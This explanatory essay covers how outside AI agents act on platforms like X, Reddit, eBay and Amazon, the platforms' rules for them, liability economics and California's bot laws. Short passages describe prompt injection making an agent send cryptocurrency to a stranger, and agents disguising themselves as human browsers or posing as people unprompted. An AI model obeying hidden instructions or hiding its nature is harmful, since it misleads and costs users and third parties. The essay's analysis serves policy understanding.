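# What platforms owe when AI agents they did not build act on them

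## How outside AI agents reach a platform, and who stands behind them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking a series of actions, rather than only giving answers. People now use agents to read, post, buy and write messages for them on social networks, marketplaces and other online platforms. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) date this change to late 2025. They argue that before then, agents failed at so many web tasks that the question of whether they should perform them hardly came up.

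An outside agent is one that acts on a platform that neither built nor runs it, such as a shopping assistant that logs in to a marketplace run by a different company. An autonomous account is a platform account whose posts or actions are mostly decided by an agent. In March 2026, for instance, an agent named TomWikiAssist, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Pattison and colleagues recount that volunteer reviewers soon flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it.

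### How agents differ from bots

Platforms have hosted automated accounts for years. *About automated account labels*, a help page from X (formerly Twitter), gives as examples bots that find vaccine appointments and bots that warn of disasters early. Such a bot runs a script whose author decided in advance what it would post and what would trigger each post.

With an agent, the author or user decides much less. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write that the user sets the goal, and the AI determines the means and changes them as new information comes in. Someone who tells an agent to build a following among cyclists has not decided whom it will answer or what it will say, and may learn both afterwards. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, applies a stricter test. To be included, a system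 had to do most of a task without its user, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, use software tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions), change things in the world as well as talk about them, and handle loosely worded requests.

Pattison and colleagues also consider whose work the software does. Most older bots did things no human visitor could do by hand, such as copying a competitor's whole price list every night. An agent can do that too, but its user can also limit it to what the user could do and has a right to do. Bots of the older kind are still active. According to Cloudflare figures that Pattison and colleagues cite, on the sites Cloudflare protects, programs collecting training data for AI models produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users.

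The categories overlap, since an agent may use a simple scraper for part of its task. Autonomy also comes in degrees, from agents whose users approve each step to agents whose users only watch. Whether an account counts as autonomous depends on who decides most of what it does, which a platform cannot observe directly.

### The old signals

Until about 2024, sites managed automated visitors largely through two conventions and some detective work. One convention is robots.txt, a plain text file that a site keeps at a fixed address to list which automated visitors should stay away from which pages. It is a request that works only when the visitor's maker chooses to honour it. OpenAI, for example, runs a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) called GPTBot. If a site's robots.txt disallows GPTBot, OpenAI treats that as a sign that the site's content should not be used to train its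 models.

The other convention is the User-Agent string, a short line of text naming the software that a browser or other program sends with each page request. An ordinary browser's string might contain "Chrome" and the name of an operating system, while the crawler's contains "GPTBot". A program can send a false string, so sites also checked the visitor's IP address (the number of its network connection), looked for technical traces of browsers running without a screen, and watched for requests that came faster than a human could click.

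Agents have weakened both conventions. Google publishes a User-Agent string and a list of IP addresses for Google-Agent, the name under which agents on Google's servers browse and take actions for users, so a site can recognise it. But Google classes it with programs that "generally ignore robots.txt rules", giving as its reason that a user asked for the page. This is partly reasonable, since a person using a browser doesn't consult robots.txt either, but it leaves the site without its one means of asking these agents to stay away.

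Staufer and colleagues found that the developers of only 7 of the 30 agents in the index publish stable User-Agent strings and IP addresses. Another 6 agents explicitly use strings resembling Chrome's from home or local connections, so their visits look like a person's. The string can mislead even when the developer identifies the agent in another way. When the programmer Simon Willison looked at a visit from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025, its User-Agent string was that of ordinary Chrome, and OpenAI's name appeared only in a separate signature.

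### Three routes in

A platform builds an application programming interface, or API, so that software can send it structured commands, such as an instruction to post a given text from a given account, instead of using the buttons on a page. The developer first registers an app with the platform. The user then approves the app on the platform's own page, and the platform issues an access token, a string of characters that the app attaches to its commands. According to X's *Obtaining Access Tokens using 3-legged OAuth flow*, the token specifies which account the app acts for, and the user can revoke it at any time.

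When an agent acts through the API, the platform knows which app sent each command, for which account, and how often. It can therefore easily apply a rate limit, which caps how many actions an account or program may take in a given time. X gives developers the example of 900 requests in any fifteen minutes, counted per user token or per app depending on how the app logs in. A platform can also set conditions for access, and X tells people who run bots through the API to state what the account is and who is responsible for it. The platform cannot tell from the API whether a person or a model wrote a post, because text that a person typed into a third-party app arrives in the same form as text that a model wrote.

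Some agents work through **a browser on the developer's servers**, using the same pages and buttons as people do. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a current example, which reads pages, clicks, fills in forms, and carries on after the user has shut down their own computer. It keeps its own cookies, the small files by which a site recognises a returning browser, and has none of the user's existing sign-ins. The user signs in through a secure form, and the browser stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. ChatGPT is supposed to stop and ask before it makes a payment or confirms a booking.

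The platform receives requests from a familiar account in an unfamiliar browser, usually at an address in a data centre. OpenAI also signs the requests so that a site can check that they came from ChatGPT (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives the method). A site can block the agent, and OpenAI tells its customers that each website ultimately decides whether to allow access. The platform still does not learn what the user asked for or whether the user is watching. The route can also change between tasks, because ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of the browser when the app can do the task directly.

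**Some agents work in a browser on the user's own device, where the user is already logged in.** OpenAI supplies an extension that lets ChatGPT work in the user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where the user has already signed in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes a similar extension that lets Claude click, type and fill in forms. No new login occurs, and the platform receives the cookies it issued to its customer from the customer's usual browser and home connection. Unless the developer adds some mark, the platform can judge only by behaviour, such as the pace and order of the clicks and the path of the mouse. Pattison and colleagues point out that agents can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away, so behaviour is a weaker clue than it was.

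OpenClaw is free, open-source agent software that people run on their own computers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025. The owner connects it to a model of their choice and sends it orders through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. It can then browse the web, fill in forms, read and write files and run commands. It can use its own separate browser or attach to the Chrome session in which its owner is signed in. OpenClaw's *Multi-profile and existing-session attach* warns that attaching to the owner's session is riskier, because the agent can act inside the owner's accounts.

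A non-profit foundation looks after OpenClaw, and by default an installed copy sends the foundation nothing except a daily version check, according to OpenClaw. So when an OpenClaw agent misbehaves on a platform, no company runs a service that it could switch off to stop it. A firm that supplies the agent's model might cut off the owner, but OpenClaw also works with models that run on the owner's machine. The platform can then turn only to the owner, if it can identify them.

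### Who stands behind an agent

An agent's operator is the person or firm that starts it and on whose behalf it acts. The developer built the agent or supplies it as a service. The platform is where it acts. The agent also affects people who read its posts or sell it goods but had no part in sending it.

The developer's role is often split among several parties. With OpenClaw, a laboratory may have trained the model, volunteers and the foundation's staff wrote the agent software, and a stranger may have written an extra ability that the operator installed. Reed and colleagues argue that nobody in such a chain has the complete picture. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while users know their own purposes but may not know the weaknesses. Platforms are worse off on both counts, because they see the agent's conduct but often don't know the goal,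 the model or the operator. A platform may also have no dealings with the developer and no way to negotiate terms, as Staufer and colleagues observe of browser agents.

### What a platform might owe

Disclosure, one of four disputed duties, means telling people or other machines that an account or visitor is automated and who stands behind it. A platform might require operators to do this or add labels itself. It cannot count on developers to disclose, because Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosure by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and the makers of business products generally leave disclosure to the customer.

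Rate limits are simple on an API, where the cap applies to a program. When a person and an agent share a browser, the platform can cap only the account, so the limit also restricts the person. Platforms also monitor for automated or harmful conduct, but if nothing identifies the agents, they have to watch everyone to find them. Takedown is the removal of a post, an account or a piece of software, after a complaint or on the platform's own initiative.

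Some people claim that platforms have a fifth duty, access. It rests on delegation, in which a user grants an agent some of their own rights on a platform. Pattison and colleagues argue that a person who may use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, and that the platform should need a good reason to refuse. Access does not strictly contradict the other four duties, but it conflicts with them in practice, because a filter strict enough to stop agents that hide will also stop some that a customer has properly authorised.

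### Three cases

The first case is an account that replies to strangers on its own, such as one whose operator has told an agent to find conversations about personal finance and join in. In February 2026 X blocked most automated replies of this kind through its API. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that programs may now reply only where the original author has mentioned or quoted them, a restriction that doesn't apply to replies by hand. The outlet expected automated reply businesses to fail unless people typed the replies themselves. That holds for the API, but an agent in a browser can type into the same reply box as a person. Moving the agent to a browser also removes the token and app registration that X could have used to recognise it.

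A shopping agent that uses its owner's marketplace login raises a different difficulty. Nobody need be deceived about whose money it is spending, but only the owner has consented to its use, not the marketplace. When the owner asks for running shoes under a certain price, the agent opens the marketplace in the owner's account, compares offers and places the order. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent, and later sued. Perplexity's general position, as quoted by Staufer and colleagues, is that an AI assistant works "just like a human assistant". Besides security, advertising revenue is at stake, because a person who shops through an agent may never see the marketplace's advertisements.

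The remaining case involves an add-on, which is a skill, extension or app from a store that gives an agent new abilities or access. Suppose an OpenClaw user installs one that lets the agent read and send the user's email. Those affected include everyone whose old emails are in the inbox. Two platforms are involved, and each sees little of what happens. The email provider sees an access token or a browser session, and may not see the add-on at all. The store can inspect the add-on when its author uploads it but can't see the messages the agent later sends, so it has to do most of its monitoring before the agent acts. ClawHub, the store for OpenClaw add-ons, runs a security review of every upload, and in October 2026 OpenClaw announced that the review now included a tool from the Chinese company Tencent.

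There are three main views on who is responsible when outside agents act on a platform. The first is that platforms set the terms of entry and operators are responsible for what their agents do. The second is that platforms owe the public protection from agents that conceal what they are or cause harm. The third is that platforms owe their users access for the agents those users have authorised. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how much harm outside agents have done so far, whether a platform can tell an agent from a person, whether anyone can make agents identify themselves, and whether labels, rate limits and removals work. The rest is about law and fairness, especially what existing law requires when an outside agent posts or sells, whether a platform may shut out an agent that its own customer sent, and how far a store is responsible for the add-ons it distributes.

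## The view that platforms set the terms and operators answer for their agents

People who hold this view think a platform may decide whether to admit outside agents and how those agents must behave. They also think whoever starts an agent is responsible for what it does, just as they are for everything else that happens under their account. A person could accept one claim without the other. For example, a platform could admit every agent and still hold operators responsible, which is roughly what happens on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

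Platforms mostly write this view into their terms of service without arguing for it at length. Blaine Nielsen argues for much of it in E-Commerce Times' *AI Buying Agents Raise New Accountability Questions*. He is an executive at Rithum, which sells software to brands and retailers that trade on marketplaces, so he has a business interest in how marketplaces treat agents.

### The case for the view

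A platform has built its service, pays to run it, and has told its users what sort of place it is. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told users in March 2026 that the site's product had always been human conversation. He wanted to make sure that on Reddit "you know when you're talking to a person and when you're not" (Social Media Today). If agents join the discussions unannounced, Reddit has let down its other users, including those who will never run an agent. It has also let down the advertisers and AI companies that pay for access to those discussions because they believe people wrote them, a point made by PPC Land (2026).

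The platform also has to deal with the problems when automation goes wrong. Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. Nielsen expects some marketplace shoppers to demand refunds by arguing that their agent made the purchase, not them. He thinks agents in auctions could overbid, or bid so fast that people could hardly take part. These are forecasts and he gives no cases, but the marketplace and its sellers would have to handle the complaints.

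Platforms can also act faster than legislatures. Cubbins reported for PiunikaWeb that X limited automated replies through its API on February 23, 2026, with immediate effect. A legislature would have needed months at least, and by then the spammers would probably have changed their methods.

The argument for holding the operator responsible is that the operator chose the agent, gave it a goal and a login, and can usually stop it, while the platform may know nothing about any of this. Nielsen compares a shopping agent to older arrangements in which one party buys for another, where the account holder remains responsible. Operators are also more likely to check what an agent is doing if they could lose an account over its conduct.

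### What the platforms require

X has the most detailed rules of the five platforms compared here. In its developer guidelines, X tells anyone who runs an automated account through the API to switch on an "Automated" label, to state in the profile that the account is a bot and who operates it, and to link it to an account that a person manages. The bot must leave people alone when they ask, and X bans all automated likes.

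X's *Automation rules* (2026) also require X's prior written approval for any AI reply bot. An approved bot may reply only to people who have in some way invited it, and only once per interaction. X specifically forbids automated replies to strangers just because their posts contain a keyword, which rules out the account described earlier that looks for conversations about personal finance and joins in. The February API change enforces part of this rule automatically, but Cubbins notes that X exempted its Enterprise customers and what it calls Public Utility apps. A large customer can therefore still send replies that the API would block from a small developer.

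X also wants all automation to go through the API, and says scripting its website may lead to permanent suspension. On its face, this covers the browser agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who asks ChatGPT to post on X from their own Chrome window risks their own account, while OpenAI loses nothing. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, has said that where no human is tapping the screen, X will probably suspend the account and any associated with it, "even if you're just experimenting". According to Social Media Today, he also said that X aims to support legitimate uses of agents but needs time to do it properly. In the meantime, he said, anyone with a critical need can use the official API.

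X tells its users that "you are ultimately responsible for the actions taken with your account", including actions by apps they have connected to it. The warning opens a page that X describes as mainly for developers, so many users may never read it. X also requires developers to have more than permission to access an account before their apps act in it automatically. They must describe the automated actions, get the user's express consent to them, and stop when the user asks.

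Reddit is more welcoming, provided that the agent registers. Under its policy of March 25, 2026, accounts that use automation in permitted ways carry an [App] label next to their names. Bots that Reddit detects without the label face restrictions and possibly a ban, according to Social Media Today. In a later clarification of its rules, Reddit uses "app" for everything from simple bots to AI agents. One labelled automated account is acceptable, but nobody may use scripts or agents to create accounts. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* also requires developers to get approval before they collect data through the API and forbids them to disguise their purpose. If an account merely looks automated, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it.

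Huffman chose not to regulate AI-written text across Reddit, calling it annoying but part of how people will communicate. A person may therefore paste in a comment that ChatGPT wrote, with no label, unless the community forbids such comments, but an agent that posts the same words by itself needs the label. Reddit's rule depends on who is posting, whereas X's approval rule for AI replies also depends on how the reply was written.

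**eBay requires permission first.** Since February 20, 2026, its user agreement has specifically barred buy-for-me agents, bots driven by large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and any process that tries to place an order without human review, unless eBay has expressly permitted them. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* sets the old and new wording side by side. The change is smaller than the headlines suggested, because eBay already prohibited access by "automated means" for any purpose without its permission, and the new words are bracketed examples.

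eBay's prohibition covers automated access for any purpose, and ordering without human review is only one example. An agent therefore may not fill a shopper's basket even if the shopper presses the last button, though the reference to human review could suggest otherwise. eBay had already put similar instructions in its robots.txt file in December 2025, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. TechSpot quotes a sentence from the file: "Checkouts are strictly for human users."

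Amazon allows agents that identify themselves, subject to its *Conditions of Use* (2025). These define an agent as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or organisation, which is much broader than AI and could include an ordinary script. Every request from an agent must carry the word "Agent" and the agent's name in its User-Agent string. An agent may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing and browsing, or solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs). If anyone asks whether it is a computer, it must answer truthfully. Amazon may restrict any agent at its sole discretion, and an agent must stay away once Amazon has asked it to.

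An agent can identify itself in some other way and still break these terms. The ChatGPT visit that Willison examined was signed, but it would not have met Amazon's requirement because its User-Agent string did not name the agent.

Sellers have similar duties. Amazon announced in *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* that agents must identify themselves, comply with a new Agent Policy and stop when told. The sellers who replied were mostly puzzled or angry. One asked whether the policy covered the software that fetches orders and sends back tracking numbers. Another asked about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon on sellers' behalf. A third pointed out that the link to the policy led to the wrong page.

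**Moltbook puts the responsibility entirely on the operator.** It is a site like Reddit where AI agents write the posts, and Meta bought it in March 2026. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026) recounts that Moltbook had five short rules before the purchase. They made agents responsible for what they posted and expected the humans to monitor them. Within days of the purchase, new terms made users "solely responsible" for their agents' actions and omissions. According to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, this applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise". The new terms at least make someone liable who can pay damages, which an agent cannot do because it owns nothing.

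| Platform | Who may run an agent | Label | Limits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Anyone using the API; AI reply bots need written approval | "Automated" on the profile, operator's name, link to a human-managed account | Replies by invitation only, one per interaction; no automated likes; no scripting of the website | Less visibility in search, loss of API access, or suspension, which may be permanent |
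| Reddit | Developers who register their app | [App] beside the account name | API access needs approval; no unauthorised scraping; no automated creation of accounts | Restrictions or a ban |
| eBay | Only those with eBay's express permission | None in the clause on agents | No automated access of any kind without permission | None in the clause on agents |
| Amazon | Anyone whose agent identifies itself, until Amazon objects | "Agent" and the agent's name in every request | No imitating people, no solving CAPTCHAs, and any further limit Amazon sets | Loss of access; Amazon may also close the account |
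| Moltbook | Users aged 13 or over, or younger with a parent's consent, who sign up through X | The whole network is for agents | None among the reported changes | The user answers for whatever the agent does |

Only X requires the public to be able to see who operates an agent. Reddit's label shows readers that they are dealing with a machine. Amazon's string gives information to Amazon, which usually knows the account holder from the login anyway, but sellers learn nothing from it.

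### When the operator is not at fault

The argument about operators is weakest where it relies on choice. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as though they came from its owner. Tech Policy Press asks who is liable when such an attack makes an agent send $500 in cryptocurrency to a stranger. It argues that people who gave OpenClaw access to their accounts made a reasonable choice to use a powerful tool, but did not consent to hidden instructions or to malware that later steals from them. The user is still responsible under terms like Moltbook's.

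That result has some merit. Running a program that strangers can hijack is also a choice, and some owners make it carelessly. The security company SecurityScorecard found at least 220,000 OpenClaw installations exposed by faulty settings, according to Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear* (2026). Someone has to bear the loss, and the platform did not choose those settings.

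But the hidden instruction may be in a post on the platform itself. The platform can search its own posts for such text and remove it for everyone, while the operator may never see it. Developers also know of weaknesses in their models that users don't, as Reed and colleagues argued. So it is hard to see why the operator alone should be responsible. Nielsen doesn't claim that either. He says that when an agent acts outside what its user authorised, responsibility will usually depend on where the failure occurred, which could be in the user's instructions, the seller's listing, the marketplace's controls or the AI provider's system.

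That supports holding the operator responsible by default, with exceptions, but not "solely" responsible. A contract between Moltbook and its user also cannot settle what an outsider, such as a stranger libeled by an agent, may claim from either of them, because the outsider never agreed to the terms.

### The platforms' own AI

X forbids developers to train AI models on its data, "except for Grok", the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. eBay's ban presumably exempts ChatGPT, because eBay had partnered with OpenAI to test its Operator agent, according to eMarketer's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*, but it applies to shopping tools from Amazon and others.

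Amazon's position is awkward in a different way, because it sends agents out as well as receiving them. It introduced a Buy for Me feature in April 2025, and EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* cites it as an example of what eBay was trying to keep out. Amazon also runs a program called Amzn-User, which fetches live web pages to answer questions from users of Alexa, its voice assistant. Amazon warns site owners that this program "may not follow all robots.txt directives", since a user may have prompted the visit. Sites can recognise the program by its name, so Amazon identifies its agent as it asks others to, but it does not promise to follow a site's wishes as it expects others to follow its own. One seller on Amazon's forum complained that the company scrapes other sites to judge sellers' prices, while sellers can't scrape their own listings to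 catch Amazon's mistakes.

How much this matters depends on why the platform is entitled to set terms. If the reason is that it owns the service, it may favour its own products unless competition law prevents it. If the reason is that it is protecting users from spam and fraud, any exception needs a justification related to those harms. The exception for Grok has no such justification, because the number of bots that reply to a post doesn't depend on whether xAI or a rival trains on it.

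A partner's exemption is easier to defend, since a marketplace can test a partner's agent and agree limits with its developer. Nielsen says that giving authenticated agents access lets platforms control rates and verify identity, and he also lists "monetization" as an advantage. A platform that admits agents on published safety conditions is protecting its users, but if only firms with a deal can meet those conditions, it is also selling access. An outsider will find it hard to tell how much of each the platform is doing.

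The platforms answer that they can still allow agents. eBay's clause allows for permission, Bier promises support for legitimate agents, and the sample name in Amazon's terms is "AmazonAgent", which suggests that Amazon expects its own agents to identify themselves in the same way. Users can also go elsewhere. Nielsen himself warns that eBay risks a backlash in favour of marketplaces that welcome agents, although he thinks those marketplaces are more likely to have problems with unauthorised purchases and wrong items.

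That pressure is probably weak for now, because few customers have yet lost anything they were used to. Only 15% of shoppers in Rithum's survey had used AI to complete a purchase. The security company Human Security found that checkout and payment made up 3% of agents' shopping activity in 2025, according to Gizmodo.

### Enforcement and sudden changes

Reddit publishes more figures than the others. Spam accounted for 54% of the removals its staff made between July and December 2025. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that new AI tools cut users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day. None of these figures separates AI agents from simple scripts or gives the share of removals that affected real people by mistake. PPC Land corrected its article to clarify that the 100,000 accounts a day reflect a long-standing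 operation, so that figure is not evidence that the March policy changed anything.

Users worry about the missing error rate. One Reddit user, responding to Huffman's announcement, described losing an Instagram account after a mistaken flag. She sent in videos of herself but still found no human to appeal to. Huffman responds to such fears by saying that checks on Reddit will be rare and won't affect most users, which may well be true, but nobody outside the company can verify it.

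X and Amazon give outsiders even less information. X lists its penalties in its rules, but not how often it applies them. It reserves the right to audit developers once a year, and forbids them to disclose its rate limits or measure its performance against competitors. Amazon reintroduced compulsory arbitration for most customer disputes on August 14, 2026, calling it "a fast and efficient way to resolve concerns". PPC Land (2026) points out that if Amazon penalises a customer for using an agent, a single arbitrator will usually hear the dispute, and the decision will set no precedent for other customers. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, by contrast, will produce published rulings.

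Changing rules quickly helps a platform fight spammers, but it also hurts developers who follow the rules. X gave developers no transition period in February. Amazon posted its seller policy on February 17 and applied it fifteen days later, while sellers were still asking what it covered. A platform can reasonably say that a long warning about a spam filter would mostly benefit spammers, but that reason doesn't apply to a seller's order software.

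Reddit has given more notice, but for a bigger change. In March 2026 it invited developers to register their apps and receive a label. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October, when Reddit set January 12, 2027 as the date unregistered bots lose access (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*). The public Data API is due to close two months later, even for registered apps, and their developers must move to Devvit, a system for building apps that Reddit runs. Meanwhile, Reddit has been promoting its own AI moderation tools, including Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post fits a community's rules (The Next Web, 2026).

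Reddit can fairly answer that much moderation already runs on its own systems. Volunteer moderators made more than 81 million removals in the second half of 2025, 68.6% of them through software, and the examples Reddit gives of that software are its own Automoderator and apps built on Devvit. Volunteers who wrote their tools in Python for the public API are worse off. Even if they registered and labelled their bots as Reddit asked, they have until March to rebuild them on Reddit's system or give them up.

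## The view that platforms owe the public protection from undisclosed and harmful agents

People who hold this view think a platform has duties to anyone whom an outside agent might deceive or harm, regardless of its terms of service. They want the platform to look for undisclosed agents and label or remove them, and some also want it to pay for the damage when it fails. Robert Hertzberg, a California state senator, made an early attempt to write such duties into law in 2018. He had simple bots in mind, but most of the arguments also apply to agents, some of them more strongly.

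### Why the platform should act

Someone who meets one fake account usually has nothing to compare it with. In January 2018 the New York Times reported that a company called Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts and had sold them repeatedly as followers to more than 200,000 customers. At least 55,000 of the accounts used the names, pictures or other details of real Twitter users. *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), a bill analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes the case. Visitors to a customer's page saw only a popular person, but Twitter had records of which accounts followed whom, and when. Agents make such records more important because a model can give each account its own style, so reading individual posts reveals less.

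It is also often hard to recover damages from the operator. No company keeps a list of the people who run OpenClaw agents, for example, so someone defrauded by such an agent may not know whom to sue. Even if they find the operator, the operator may have no money.

Platforms earn money from activity, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee saw a "perverse incentive" to ignore fake accounts because a social network's success depends largely on how many active users it has. Platforms also have an incentive to act against fake accounts, since advertisers pay to reach real people. *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, cites Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2024, when Meta acted against 1.4 billion fake accounts and estimated that about 3% of accounts were fake at any time. A company that does this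 is making some effort, but it alone decides how much, and other people bear most of the harm from the accounts it misses.

### What making the platform pay would do

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) uses an economic model to examine when a court should make a platform pay for harm that others do through it. The model contains firms that reach users through a platform, not AI agents, but the firms can represent the agents' operators.

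In the model, safe and harmful operators look alike to the platform. An interaction with a user is worth A to a safe operator and a larger amount, B, to a harmful one. A harmful operator causes damage of size D with probability q, and a safe one does so with a lower probability, r. Hua and Spier assume that a harmful operator gains less than the expected damage it causes (B < qD), so society as a whole would be better off without it. The platform charges operators a fee for each interaction. It can also spend money on screening, and the more it spends, the more harmful operators it catches.

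If operators must pay for all the damage they do, the harmful ones lose money and stay away, and the platform doesn't need to pay anything. This supports the view that operators should answer for their agents, provided courts can find them and they can afford to pay. Partial payment also helps, because once operators pay more than (B − A)/(q − r) per incident, access is worth less to the harmful ones than to the safe ones, and the platform can set a fee that only the safe ones will pay. The platform may still need some liability of its own before it wants to set that fee.

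Below that amount the fee doesn't work, because harmful operators will pay more for access than safe ones. The platform then has to screen. Suppose operators can pay nothing and a court makes the platform pay L for each incident. The platform sets its fee at A, the most that safe operators will pay. Each harmful interaction brings in A and costs the platform qL on average, so the platform screens only if

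qL > A.

It screens too much, by the standard of everyone's gains and losses added together, if

L > D − (B − A)/q.

For example, suppose each instance of damage costs $100. A harmful operator gains $30 from an interaction and causes damage half the time, while a safe one gains $20 and causes damage one time in twenty. The platform's fee is then $20. A harmful interaction produces a net loss of $20 across all parties, which is $50 in expected damage minus the operator's $30 gain.

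| Platform pays per incident | Average bill for a harmful interaction | Platform's result after the $20 fee | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | Gains $20 | None |
| $40 | $20 | Breaks even | None |
| $60 | $30 | Loses $10 | Too little |
| $80 | $40 | Loses $20 | The right amount |
| $100 | $50 | Loses $30 | Too much |

When the platform pays the full $100, it will spend up to $30 to stop an interaction whose net cost to everyone is only $20. The $10 difference is the harmful operator's gain after paying the fee, which the platform ignores but Hua and Spier count. Many people would not count a swindler's profit as a benefit, and if we leave it out, full liability produces the right amount of screening in this example. It makes more sense to count the gain of a careless hobbyist whose agent does useful work for its owner but occasionally harms strangers.

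Hua and Spier argue that marketplaces need less liability than social networks. Buyers who expect bad goods will pay less, which cuts the marketplace's income and gives it a reason to screen. If buyers could see how carefully it screens, and took all the harm into account, liability would be unnecessary and might make things worse. In practice they rarely see the screening, and some of the harm falls on other people. A social network faces less pressure to screen because its users don't agree to each interaction. An agent that replies to strangers is closer to the social network case.

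Hua and Spier also consider a platform that blocks safe operators by mistake, and find that it should face at least as much liability as before. It loses a fee whenever it blocks a safe operator, which makes it reluctant to screen. But most people pay nothing for a social network account, so the network loses little by removing one. In the basic model, the fee also equals a safe operator's entire gain, so the operator loses nothing when the platform blocks it. A person who loses a social network account can lose ten years of messages and contacts. The model is therefore useful for predicting whether a platform will screen at all, but not for estimating how much harm its mistakes will do.

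### California's bot law

American platforms rarely face liability of this kind, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives them broad immunity for hosting what others post. European and British law puts more duties on platforms. Hertzberg's bill, SB 1001, gave platforms specific duties rather than trying to make them pay damages, and those duties stayed in the bill for about three months.

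The California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018), in its March 14 version, required platforms with at least 50 million monthly visitors in the United States to let users report suspected bots. A platform had 72 hours to investigate each report and decide whether to label the account or remove it. It also had to send regular reports to the state's Attorney General. On May 25, the Senate extended these duties to platforms of any size and required reports to the Attorney General only on request. It passed the bill in that form on May 30, by 26 votes to 10.

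The June 21 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) shows that the Assembly struck out all of these duties. Business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association had complained that the duties would place "onerous burdens" on websites and fail to stop bad actors. Civil-liberties campaigners had also pressed for the change. The Assembly passed the reduced bill by 64 votes to 14, the Senate agreed, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 28, 2018. A stricter bill, AB 1950, would have required social media sites to find automated accounts themselves, label them and link each one to a person. Its author replaced its contents, and it died in committee.

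The law took effect on July 1, 2019. It defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts do not come from a person. It forbids anyone to mislead a person in California about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

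The operator of the account described earlier, which finds conversations about personal finance and joins in, probably breaks the law if they use it to sell a course and mean people to take it for a human. If the operator only wants followers, the law probably doesn't apply. The law requires an intent to mislead, but unlike a scripted bot, an agent may pass itself off as a person when its operator never asked it to and doesn't know.

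The law also says it "does not impose a duty on service providers of online platforms", and gives web hosts and internet providers as examples. This sentence was probably meant to exempt only companies that supply platforms, because the Senate added nearly the same sentence in April 2018, when the bill still gave platforms duties. People usually read it as exempting the platforms themselves. Platforms have no duties under this law on either reading, because the Assembly later deleted those duties from the bill.

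California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), introduced by Assembly Member Lori Wilson, would have extended the state's bot disclosure rule beyond sales and votes. Anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot in its first message, answered truthfully when asked what it was, and did not try to mislead people about its identity. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for a human, and it set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The duty to "ensure" disclosure would have applied even to an operator whose agent posed as a person without being told to.

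AB 410 also deleted the sentence about service providers. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, welcomed this as the end of the platforms' exemption, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the deletion more narrowly, to mean that platforms that use bots to communicate with people would have to disclose those bots. The Assembly committee's reading fits the text better, because every duty in the bill falls on "a person who uses a bot", and a platform doesn't use a bot just because somebody else runs one on it.

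AB 410 passed the Assembly by 77 votes to 2, and Microsoft supported it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee warned in *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) of unknown but possibly significant costs to the courts, and it held the bill on August 29, 2025, which stopped it for that year. California has since adopted a disclosure duty, beginning in 2027, for large businesses that use AI chatbots, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026).

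### Laws about content

Legislators have had more success with duties about content than with duties about accounts. California's AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, extended the state's AI Transparency Act to large online platforms. These platforms must detect and disclose provenance data, information attached to a file that records where it came from, such as which AI system made it. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) records that late amendments removed several other requirements for platforms.

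AB 853 set January 1, 2027 as the start of platforms' duties under California's AI Transparency Act, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). The act's original duties, which fall on the makers of generative AI systems, took effect in August 2026. SB 1000, in force since September 30, 2026, extended the act to makers of publicly available generative AI systems of any size, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Before that, the act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users.

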